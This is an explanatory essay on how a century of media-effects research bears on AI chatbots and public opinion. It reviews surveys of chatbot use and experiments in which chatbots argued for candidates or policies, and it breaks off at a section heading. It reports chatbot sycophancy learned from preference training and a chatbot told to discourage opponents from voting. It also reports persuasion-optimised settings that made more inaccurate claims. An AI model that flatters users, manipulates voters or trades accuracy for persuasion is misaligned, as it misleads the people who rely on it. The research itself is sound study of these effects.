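# Conversational AI and public opinion: what a century of media-effects research predicts

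## What media research found before AI, and what an assistant changes

Media effects are the changes that a message or medium causes in what people know, think or do. Researchers have measured them since the 1940s, at first in newspapers and radio and later in television, cable and social media. Their central finding on politics has been that media seldom convert people to the other side, and more often make them surer of the side they were already on. AI assistants, or chatbots, are the newest medium to which this finding might apply. An assistant is the product a person talks to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. It consists of a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, plus the instructions, filters, search tools and memory that the company has added. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research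 Center, a US polling organisation, found that about half of American adults use one. People can argue with an assistant, which nobody could do with a newspaper, and two people who ask it the same question may read different answers, so conclusions from the age of radio may not hold for it. The older research contains several separate claims about how opinion moves, and some may hold for assistants even if others don't.

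### From propaganda to minimal effects

Media-effects research grew out of the First World War, when governments on both sides ran propaganda campaigns on a new scale. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written leaflets for the US Army in France, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens act on pictures in their heads of a world they mostly cannot see, so whoever supplies those pictures has some power over how they act. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the political scientist Harold Lasswell catalogued the stories and symbols governments used to stir up hatred of the enemy, keep their allies friendly and wear down enemy morale. Researchers of this generation assumed that propaganda had large effects, but they had little means of measuring them. Few held the cruder "hypodermic needle" theory that later textbooks attributed to them, in which a message passes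 straight into a passive audience.

Researchers using better methods in the 1940s found smaller effects. Paul Lazarsfeld's team interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that few changed sides. Carl Hovland and other psychologists working for the US Army ran controlled experiments in which some units of soldiers watched a film from the *Why We Fight* series and comparable units did not. Soldiers who had seen *The Battle of Britain* knew much more about the air war of 1940 but were hardly more willing to fight. In Cincinnati, civic groups spent six months in 1947 and 1948 promoting the United Nations through leaflets, radio and public meetings. Shirley Star and Helen Hughes surveyed residents before and after the campaign and found that they remained about as ignorant of the organisation, because the campaign had mainly reached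 people who were already interested.

Joseph Klapper drew this work together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), the book usually associated with the phrase "minimal effects". He made a more careful claim than the phrase suggests, arguing that mass communication ordinarily works through other influences rather than producing effects by itself. People tend to choose congenial material and to interpret and remember it in line with what they already think. They are also influenced by the groups they belong to and the individuals whose judgement they follow. Because these influences usually favour existing views, the most common result is that a view grows stronger. Small changes are less common, and people rarely switch sides.

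Klapper also described when the rule should fail. Media can change minds when the other influences are absent or themselves push toward change. They can also readily create opinions on new issues, where people have no existing views to defend. Both exceptions are relevant to assistants, because a person alone with a chatbot has no friends present to object, and many of the questions people ask it are about matters on which they have no settled view.

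### Agendas, cable and a "new era"

From the 1970s, researchers found larger effects by looking beyond whether people changed sides. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 campaign, and compared the issues they thought most important with those that filled the news available to them. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. This match could not show whether the news shaped voters' priorities or followed them, so Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, in *News That Matters* (1987), altered recorded newscasts and had ordinary residents watch them over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about defence came to think it a more serious problem and gave it more weight when they judged the president. Other work showed how far people take their opinions from politicians they trust. This process is central to John Zaller's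 model, in which a message must first reach a person and then be accepted.

Most of this evidence came from a period when three American networks broadcast the news at the same hour and people watched it partly because nothing else was on. Cable and the internet gave them alternatives. Markus Prior argued in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that viewers who preferred entertainment then stopped watching the news altogether, learned less about politics and voted less, while those who liked news watched more of it. As a result, the voting public could become more partisan even if nobody changed their mind.

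W. Lance Bennett and Iyengar took the argument further in a 2008 article, "A New Era of Minimal Effects?" They predicted that people would increasingly pick sources that suited them, because they had hundreds of channels to choose from and weaker ties to the parties, unions and churches that had once given them a common frame of reference. Persuasion would become rare again, and media would mostly confirm existing opinions. They also argued that once people choose their own sources, researchers can no longer tell from a correlation between source and opinion which came first.

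R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied to Bennett and Iyengar in 2010 that strengthening a view is itself an effect, and often a consequential one, since people act on firm opinions and give them up reluctantly. If media mostly confirm what people already believe, their effects would still be substantial, but of a different kind. They also thought Bennett and Iyengar had conflated liking agreeable material with avoiding disagreeable material. People do like agreeable material, but the evidence that they avoid the disagreeable is weaker.

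### Five terms and what they predict

Much of that exchange was about what should count as an effect, so two terms need defining. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose sources and messages that agree with them. It implies that partisans will pick assistants, or phrase their questions, to hear what they already think. Reinforcement occurs when a message strengthens a view the person already held. If reinforcement is the dominant effect, most users will finish a political conversation with an assistant more certain of the view they started with.

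Activation occurs when a message leads an undecided person to the side their background already favoured. The older findings predict that a wavering voter from a family of Democrats will come away from a series of chats a Democrat, even if the answers had a mild slant the other way in their wording, emphasis or choice of facts. Conversion is a move from one side to the other, rather than a small shift on a rating scale. The same findings predict that assistants will convert few people, even where they shift many ratings. An elite cue is a signal about what to think from a party, a leader or another trusted figure, which people use instead of studying the issue. Where voters have such a cue, it should outweigh what the assistant tells them.

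These processes can be hard to tell apart afterward. A Democrat who reads a Democratic-leaning answer and votes for the Democrat might have sought the answer out, been encouraged by it, or made up their mind because of it. Only a study that measures opinions beforehand and randomly assigns who sees which answer can distinguish the three.

### What an assistant adds

A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers. A social media feed selects different posts for each user, but the posts already exist. An assistant writes new text in response to a particular person, who can write back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter, Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat who consulted Claude about the 2026 primary. As she refined her question, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with tactical voting. Claude supplied voter guides and details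 of each race. In the mayoral race, where Taylor hoped to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, it directly recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Taylor remained loyal to her party and looked for cues from groups on her own side, as the older theory would predict. But Bass and Raman were both acceptable to that side, so party loyalty offered little guidance in choosing between them, and Klapper would have expected a message to have more influence there.

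Assistants can also carry information from one conversation into the next. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, date the change to 2024, when OpenAI introduced a memory feature in ChatGPT; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and others followed. Such features may store a user's name, job, location and preferences, along with earlier chats, even if the user never asked for this. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Princeton research group Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that ChatGPT summarizes past conversations automatically, so a remark about one's workplace may affect a later answer about whom to vote for. Even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. Personalization means changing an answer according to what the assistant knows or infers about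 the user.

This gives researchers a problem that Lazarsfeld did not have. Anyone can still read the newspapers that Ohio voters read in 1940. But an assistant's answers vary by chance even when the same person repeats a question, companies sometimes change the models and their instructions without announcing it, and many answers disappear when the user closes the page. Metaxa and Engler point out that if nobody asked a model a question last year, researchers cannot find out now how it would have answered then.

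Training may add a tendency to agree. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the estimated probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

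Suppose that people comparing two otherwise equal answers pick the one that agrees with the user 55 times in 100. The reward model will learn to score agreement about 0.2 higher, since that difference yields a probability of 0.55. The last step of training favours the higher score every time, however small the difference, so a model trained only to maximise the score would end up agreeing nearly always. In practice, developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which keeps agreement well short of that extreme. Researchers call the learned tendency to agree with or flatter the user "sycophancy".

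There is evidence for the first link in this chain. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analysed a public dataset of human preferences between answers and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later partly blamed a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

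Sycophancy and memory should make an assistant's answers differ across users, but developers also set rules that should make them more alike, especially on politics. Metaxa and Engler cite Anthropic's aim of "political even-handedness" and OpenAI's position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of the share of American adults who ask AI chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the low figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The high figure comes from a 2026 report by two civic organisations, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares the two and attributes the gap to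 how pollsters ask, and other polls make that explanation plausible.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for news or politics depend heavily on how often someone must use them to be counted. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the same responses could support a headline of 9% or 25%. When any use for anything political counts, however slight, the figure seems to be near 40%. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. Metaxa and Engler cite a March poll in which 39% had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely".

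Estimates also depend on whether they are percentages of all adults or of chatbot users. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of all adults got news from chatbots in February 2026, compared with 27% of chatbot users. Survey results vary as widely for what people intend to do as for what they already do. The newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Metaxa and Engler cite a February poll in which 39% of voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

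Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, reports that about two in ten of 2,954 adults surveyed in October 2025 had got political information from a chatbot in the previous week. When asked what they had used chatbots for, only a third of those people chose finding information about politics. The rest may have come across political content while using a chatbot for something else. A third of two in ten is about 7% of adults, close to Pew's figure of 8% a year later. The low estimate is therefore the better guide to how many people deliberately research an election with an assistant, and the high one to how many have come across any political content through one.

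Most of the deliberate users wanted facts. In the October survey, 76% of them looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026). About 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, or roughly 3% of all adults. Use was more common among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%). In Shin's data, 22% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats had used chatbots for political information in the past week, so the audience had not divided along party lines as the audience for traditional news has. Only 12% of respondents trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time, compared with 37% for traditional media.

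The share of Americans who get news from chatbots has risen since 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Survey questions about chatbots may miss the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. A person can read an AI-written account of a candidate in one of these summaries and truthfully tell a pollster that they never use a chatbot. 77% of adults say they see such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). But the summaries are more like short newspaper items than conversations, so evidence about persuasive dialogue may not apply to them.

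### Shift and spread

If assistants do move opinion, they could move people in the same direction, closer together or further apart, and we cannot tell which from an average effect. Suppose, for example, that two camps of equal size stand at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale of support for some policy.

| What happens | First camp | Second camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
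| Everyone moves down 5 points | 25 | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Everyone moves a tenth of the way to 50 | 32 | 68 | 50 | 36 |
| Each camp moves 2 points outward | 28 | 72 | 50 | 44 |

In the first case, opinion shifts but the camps stay as far apart as before. The second is convergence, in which the gap between the camps, or the spread of opinion generally, narrows. The third is one form of fragmentation, a term that also covers groups that no longer share the same facts. A researcher who reported only the average would find a 5-point effect in the first case and none in the other two, even though every person moved in both.

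The cases can also combine. If an assistant draws everyone a tenth of the way toward 40 instead of 50, the camps end at 31 and 67. The gap still falls to 36, because moving everyone a tenth of the way toward any common point shrinks it by a tenth, but the average also drops to 49. A slanted assistant could reduce disagreement while moving average opinion toward one side. None of these numbers measures affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters and can rise while disagreement on policy falls.

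None of them amounts to conversion either, if 50 marks the line between the sides, because both camps stay on the same side of it. How many people convert depends on how many start close to the line. A 5-point drop would move a voter at 53 across it, but not a voter at 70.

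## Do voters change sides? Erie County in 1940 and chatbot conversations before recent elections

Paul Lazarsfeld's Ohio study found that few voters changed sides during the 1940 campaign, and later experiments with canvassers and campaign mail found even fewer conversions. Chatbots have since produced larger shifts, but the best-known figure, 3.9 points, does not measure how many people changed sides.

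### The Ohio panel

Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet chose Erie County partly because its vote had stayed close to the national result for decades. They drew four groups of about 600 residents each. According to the archived data file, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* (2006), interviewers visited one group, the panel, every month from May to November 1940 and returned to the other three only once. The other three groups let the team check whether monthly questions about politics were changing the panel's answers.

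A panel can reveal movement that separate polls miss. If half the voters favour the Republican in May and half do in October, two polls of different people will show no change, even if a tenth of the electorate has switched in each direction.

The researchers published their results in *The People's Choice* (1944). They estimated which party each person's background favoured, using wealth, religion and whether the person lived in town or country. Well-off rural Protestants leaned Republican, and poorer urban Catholics leaned Democratic. They then compared each person's voting intentions in May and October. They classed the 53% who kept their original choice as reinforced. Another 14% were activated, and only 8%, or about 50 people, converted. The remaining quarter showed no effect or fell into mixed categories, such as people who dropped one party without taking up the other.

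These shares describe what happened during the campaign, which did not necessarily cause all of it. The team credited political messages with keeping the 53% from changing their choice, but had no comparison group that the campaign had never reached. Some of the 8% may have switched because of the war in Europe, where France fell in June. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, also caution that the time and place of the study limit how far its findings generalise.

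*The People's Choice* gives several reasons why so few people converted. About half the panel had settled on a party by May, before either party had held its convention. The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly decided already, and they saw more of their own side's material than the other's. Undecided voters, whom the parties most wanted to reach, read and listened least. Families and friends also tended to vote alike, so a person tempted to switch would hear objections at home. Those who did switch were often people with little interest in the election whose backgrounds pulled them toward both parties, such as prosperous Catholics.

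Two of these obstacles can keep a message from reaching people, and the others can limit its effect once it does. Researchers could not separate the two kinds using the Ohio interviews, but they can in an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the message.

### What canvassers and mail achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) collected experiments of this kind from real campaigns. Typically, a campaign contacts a random half of a list of voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers later compare the candidate choices of the two halves. Across 40 earlier experiments on general elections, the average effect was zero. Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and the average was again zero.

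They did find effects in two unusual situations. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters whom this might sway. Kalla and Broockman's brief *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state, canvassing them yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than canvassing voters chosen using polls, past experience and intuition. In the second situation, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effects immediately, but those effects faded before people voted.

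An average effect of zero in a general election is a stricter result than the Ohio figure, because these experiments isolate the effect of a particular contact, while the 1940 figure counts voters who switched for any reason.

### Three elections and a ballot question

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used chatbots instead of canvassers. They recruited 2,306 Americans from two online survey panels in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), said how likely they were to vote and named their choice if the election were held that day. They also wrote about the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them.

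The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump. They gave the chatbot the person's ratings and let it search the web. They instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage opponents from voting. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the main questions again. Because assignment was random, news and advertising would have reached both groups alike, so a difference between the groups afterwards was very probably due to the conversation.

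The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the Liberal Mark Carney faced the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and Poland, where the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski faced the conservative Karol Nawrocki. All participants in both countries discussed a policy issue, and the chatbots no longer had to discourage opponents from voting.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
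|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. Because the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, the gap combines both effects and is larger than the effect of a single conversation. The Canadian and Polish gaps are for chatbots with the standard instructions. When Lin and colleagues asked Poles about a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the gaps in stated vote rose to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

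Other participants in Canada and Poland talked to chatbots that were told not to use facts. The gap in preference fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. These chatbots relied on comparisons instead, likening Carney to a captain in rough seas and a skilled gardener. But their instructions also banned counterevidence and reasoned argument, so the drop reflects the loss of all three. Removing the chatbot's information about the person made no significant difference in Poland, nor did removing its detailed advice on how to persuade.

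Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that most of the chatbots' claims the team checked were accurate, but that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

The largest effects came from a less familiar question. In the week before the 2024 election, the team recruited about 500 people for an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided them by their starting position:

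- Among people between 20 and 80, those who met a chatbot arguing for the measure ended 22.7 points higher than those who met one arguing against it.
- Strong opponents, who started below 20, ended 14.8 points higher after the favourable chatbot than after a control conversation.
- Strong supporters, who started above 80, ended 5.6 points lower after the unfavourable chatbot than after a control conversation.

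We would expect this pattern from Joseph Klapper's exception for new issues. Few voters had a long-held view on psychedelics, and party loyalty guided them less than it did on Harris and Trump. Opinions on legalising cannabis, a more familiar question, did not detectably change in any group.

### Why 3.9 points is not 3.9% of voters

The most widely reported result concerns Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. After about six minutes, they had moved 3.9 points toward Harris on the preference scale (Bailey and Torres 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). This figure is an average shift, not the percentage of Trump supporters who changed sides, and that percentage can't be calculated from it.

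An average shift of 3.9 points among 100 Trump supporters, or 390 points in total, can produce different numbers of converts. If everyone moves from 90 to 86.1, nobody converts. If four people move from 98.5 to 1 and the rest stay put, four convert. If 13 people move from 65 to 35 and the rest stay put, 13 convert.

In the US experiment, many participants started at exactly 0 or 100, and a move from 100 to 96 probably changes no votes. Similarly, on psychedelics, a strong opponent who starts at 15 and rises by 14.8 points is still opposed at about 30. In the middle group, many people could have crossed 50.

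One of the journal's referees raised this point and asked for an analysis of the people who had switched. In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the corresponding author, Rand (2025), agreed that the distinction matters and pointed to the separate question about how people would vote that day, but did not say how many had crossed the midpoint.

In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, a net gain of about 25 voters among the 1,174 people in that group. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points, or about 16 people out of 1,132.

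Even these gains include more than conversions, because people could also answer that they would support a third party or stay at home. A Harris sympathiser who had planned not to vote but now intended to vote for her would add to her gain. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between Harris's gain among her own supporters and her gain among Trump's, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of almost two points either way. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot also rated their chance of voting 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated theirs 2.6 points higher. Attempts to discourage the other side's supporters from voting had no detectable effect. Some of the gain may therefore have come from getting sympathisers to vote, which is closer to activation than to conversion.

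The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. Rand puts the change in stated vote at roughly 10 percentage points among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. Some of them may have been undecided or backed a smaller party, so not all of the change was necessarily between the two main camps. But it is hard to see how a change this large could happen without a fair number of conversions.

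### What remained after six weeks

The researchers contacted the Americans again in October and early November 2024, on average 41 days after the conversation, and 1,936 of them (84%) took part. To estimate how much of the effect had lasted, the team used each person's change immediately after the chat to predict their change at the follow-up. A slope of 1 would mean that people had kept the whole change, and 0 that they had kept none of it. For candidate preference the slope was 0.34, the basis for the claim that about a third of the effect persisted. It fell to 0.25 when the team assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

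That slope may overstate how much lasted. The team defends the method with simulations that assume people report their views exactly and that any change during the session comes from the chat. In real surveys, someone whose view is around 70 might answer 74 before the chat and 68 after it without having changed their mind. When answers vary like this, the second rating helps predict the third even if the conversation did nothing, because two imprecise ratings give a better estimate of a person's view than one. The method would count some of that predictive power as persistence, even though the team adjusts for the first rating.

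Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. About 26% of the original effect remained in that comparison, which was less than one point on the scale, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They argue that an effect this small is hard to detect with fewer than 2,000 people, and their simulations support this. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one, but the two groups no longer differed in how likely they were to choose Trump. Some effect may have lasted, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

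### Would it happen in a real campaign?

Everyone in these experiments had joined a survey panel and agreed to a study involving AI. Rand concedes that such people may be easier to persuade than those who would decline, and that a campaign would find it very hard to get a candidate's opponents to talk with a chatbot. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, and people more involved in politics changed theirs less, although the effects remained significant among the distrustful and the highly involved. About 6% of the Americans dropped out between the opening questions and the end, at similar rates in both groups. Dropout therefore probably did not create the difference between the groups, but the participants were still not necessarily representative of voters.

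The setting also secured participants' attention, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window. Participants wrote about 32 words in their first message to the chatbot and only slightly fewer in later ones, so most seem to have taken the exchange seriously. Accounts differ on what they expected. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but in the published US procedure, researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its purpose only at the debriefing. People who know that a chatbot is working for a campaign may be more guarded.

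Nobody checked how participants voted. Rand explains that the team debriefed people before election day to avoid influencing the result, so it had only their stated intentions. This was a sound ethical decision, but the experiments therefore measured what people said minutes after hearing one side's case, and some of them would have reconsidered by the time they voted.

Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the study, point out that real campaigns surround people with competing messages. When another referee made a similar objection, Rand cited the changes in stated vote and the larger effects in Canada and Poland. These results show that the immediate effect can be substantial, but not that it would last after people heard a reply from the other side. The best available test is the American follow-up, which took place after several more weeks of campaigning and found that much of the effect had disappeared.

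### How far this departs from 1940

The 8% conversion rate in Ohio and the 2-point gain for Harris measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that chatbots are weaker than an old-fashioned campaign. If five voters in 100 moved to Harris and three moved away from her, Lazarsfeld's method would count eight conversions, while the net gain would be two points. The Ohio figure also covers five months of campaigning and every reason a person might have had for switching.

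Kalla and Broockman offer a fairer comparison because they also used random assignment. They found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero, so a gain of two points from one conversation is notable. But the US experiment took place about ten weeks before the election, and the researchers measured its effect immediately, which is one of the two situations in which campaign contact had already worked. The effect also faded, as it had in earlier research. The American result is therefore compatible with the older view that presidential voters seldom change sides and that early persuasion tends to wear off.

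The Canadian and Polish results are harder to reconcile with it. Those experiments ran within about a month of voting, in national elections that people cared about, and a single conversation shifted several times as many stated votes. Rand suggests that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that further facts made little difference. He also suggests that the difference between two-party and multi-party elections may have mattered, and that the American chatbots gave opponents a mixed message by trying to win them over while discouraging them from voting. The team did not test these explanations against one another.

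In all three countries, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further than people who already supported that candidate. Supporters had less room to move, since many were already at the end of the scale, but the minimal-effects account gives no reason to expect opponents to move much at all. Perhaps Ohio's voters rarely converted because they seldom listened to a courteous, well-informed case for the other party, rather than because they would have rejected one. Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, since the canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments also got voters to listen and on average changed no votes.

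## Why do conversations with AI persuade? Experiments on policy issues

Lin and colleagues' election chatbots persuaded much less when they could not use facts, but their instructions also changed in other ways. Larger experiments on policy issues have since tested the possible causes separately. Most of the evidence suggests that persuasion depends more on how much relevant information a chatbot supplies than on psychological technique or knowledge of the user. It is less clear whether the back-and-forth of a conversation itself adds to the effect.

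### Argument and conversation before AI

Hovland's team had found that wartime films taught soldiers facts without making them much keener to fight, so they knew that informing people need not persuade them. In a later Army experiment, they played soldiers radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. One version gave only the case for a long war, and the other also included opposing arguments. The two were about equally persuasive on average, but the two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk worked better on men who already expected a long one.

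At Yale, Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles, attributed either to a source the students trusted or to one they did not. The students learned the same facts either way, but more of them changed their opinions when they trusted the source. Four weeks later that difference had disappeared. In 1959, Hovland warned that experiments usually find bigger effects than surveys of real campaigns, because experimenters hold people's attention, measure opinion soon afterwards and tend to pick issues on which few people have firm views. His warning applies to most experiments with chatbots too.

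Political advertisements have little effect even when researchers make sure people see them. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, using advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. These effects varied little with the advertisement or the viewer.

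Long conversations had a better record of persuading people, at least away from elections. In Miami, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to talk with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters who had this conversation were less prejudiced than a comparison group, and the difference lasted at least three months. This method, called deep canvassing, relies on listening without judgement and exchanging personal stories, and makes little use of statistics. If conversation persuades because people feel heard, a chatbot that imitates a deep canvasser should be persuasive.

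### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea and several others. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The three experiments included more than 91,000 conversations in which a model tried to persuade a participant. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

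Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved their views by 9.4 points. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

| What the researchers varied | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
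| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Replies selected for persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Replies selected for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Among commercial models, whose makers each use their own methods, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them exceeded the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could therefore make its assistant clearly more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally,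 through an update that users would hardly notice.

The team also optimised models for persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which used the conversation so far to predict how much a given reply would shift the person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, safeguards at the large AI companies would not stop a campaign from doing the same. The commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice between them to matter.

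Of the eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing both did worse than the simple instruction. This does not undermine the Miami result, because a voter may care about being listened to by a stranger who has come to the door, and care much less when a program produces the same questions.

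Personalization added little, less than one point with every method the researchers tried. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained the model or the reward model on those details plus nine more, such as age, gender and party. The comparison does not capture everything that tailoring can do, because even a chatbot that starts with no information about the participant can answer the objections in each message.

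### More claims and more errors

To find out why some versions persuaded more, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Strategies that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all the combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

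Relevance could explain why information persuaded people in these experiments but not in Hovland's, where soldiers could learn facts without changing their attitudes. The chatbots gave facts selected to support one position on one question, often in reply to what the person had just written. Hovland's film about the air war of 1940 contained few reasons for an American soldier to want to fight in 1943. Neither team tested this explanation.

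The claims were mostly accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search, whose ratings closely tracked those of professionals, judged 81% of them more accurate than not. Accuracy tended to fall, however, as persuasion rose:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.
- When the researchers told that version to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
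- Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the team told it to make up information than when they told it to use facts. That was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also had no detectable extra effect across all conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that a model pushed to make many claims runs short of good ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable, since training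 the open models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

Rand, a senior author of both this study and the election experiments, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. A fact-checker who scores claims one at a time would miss such omissions.

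### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

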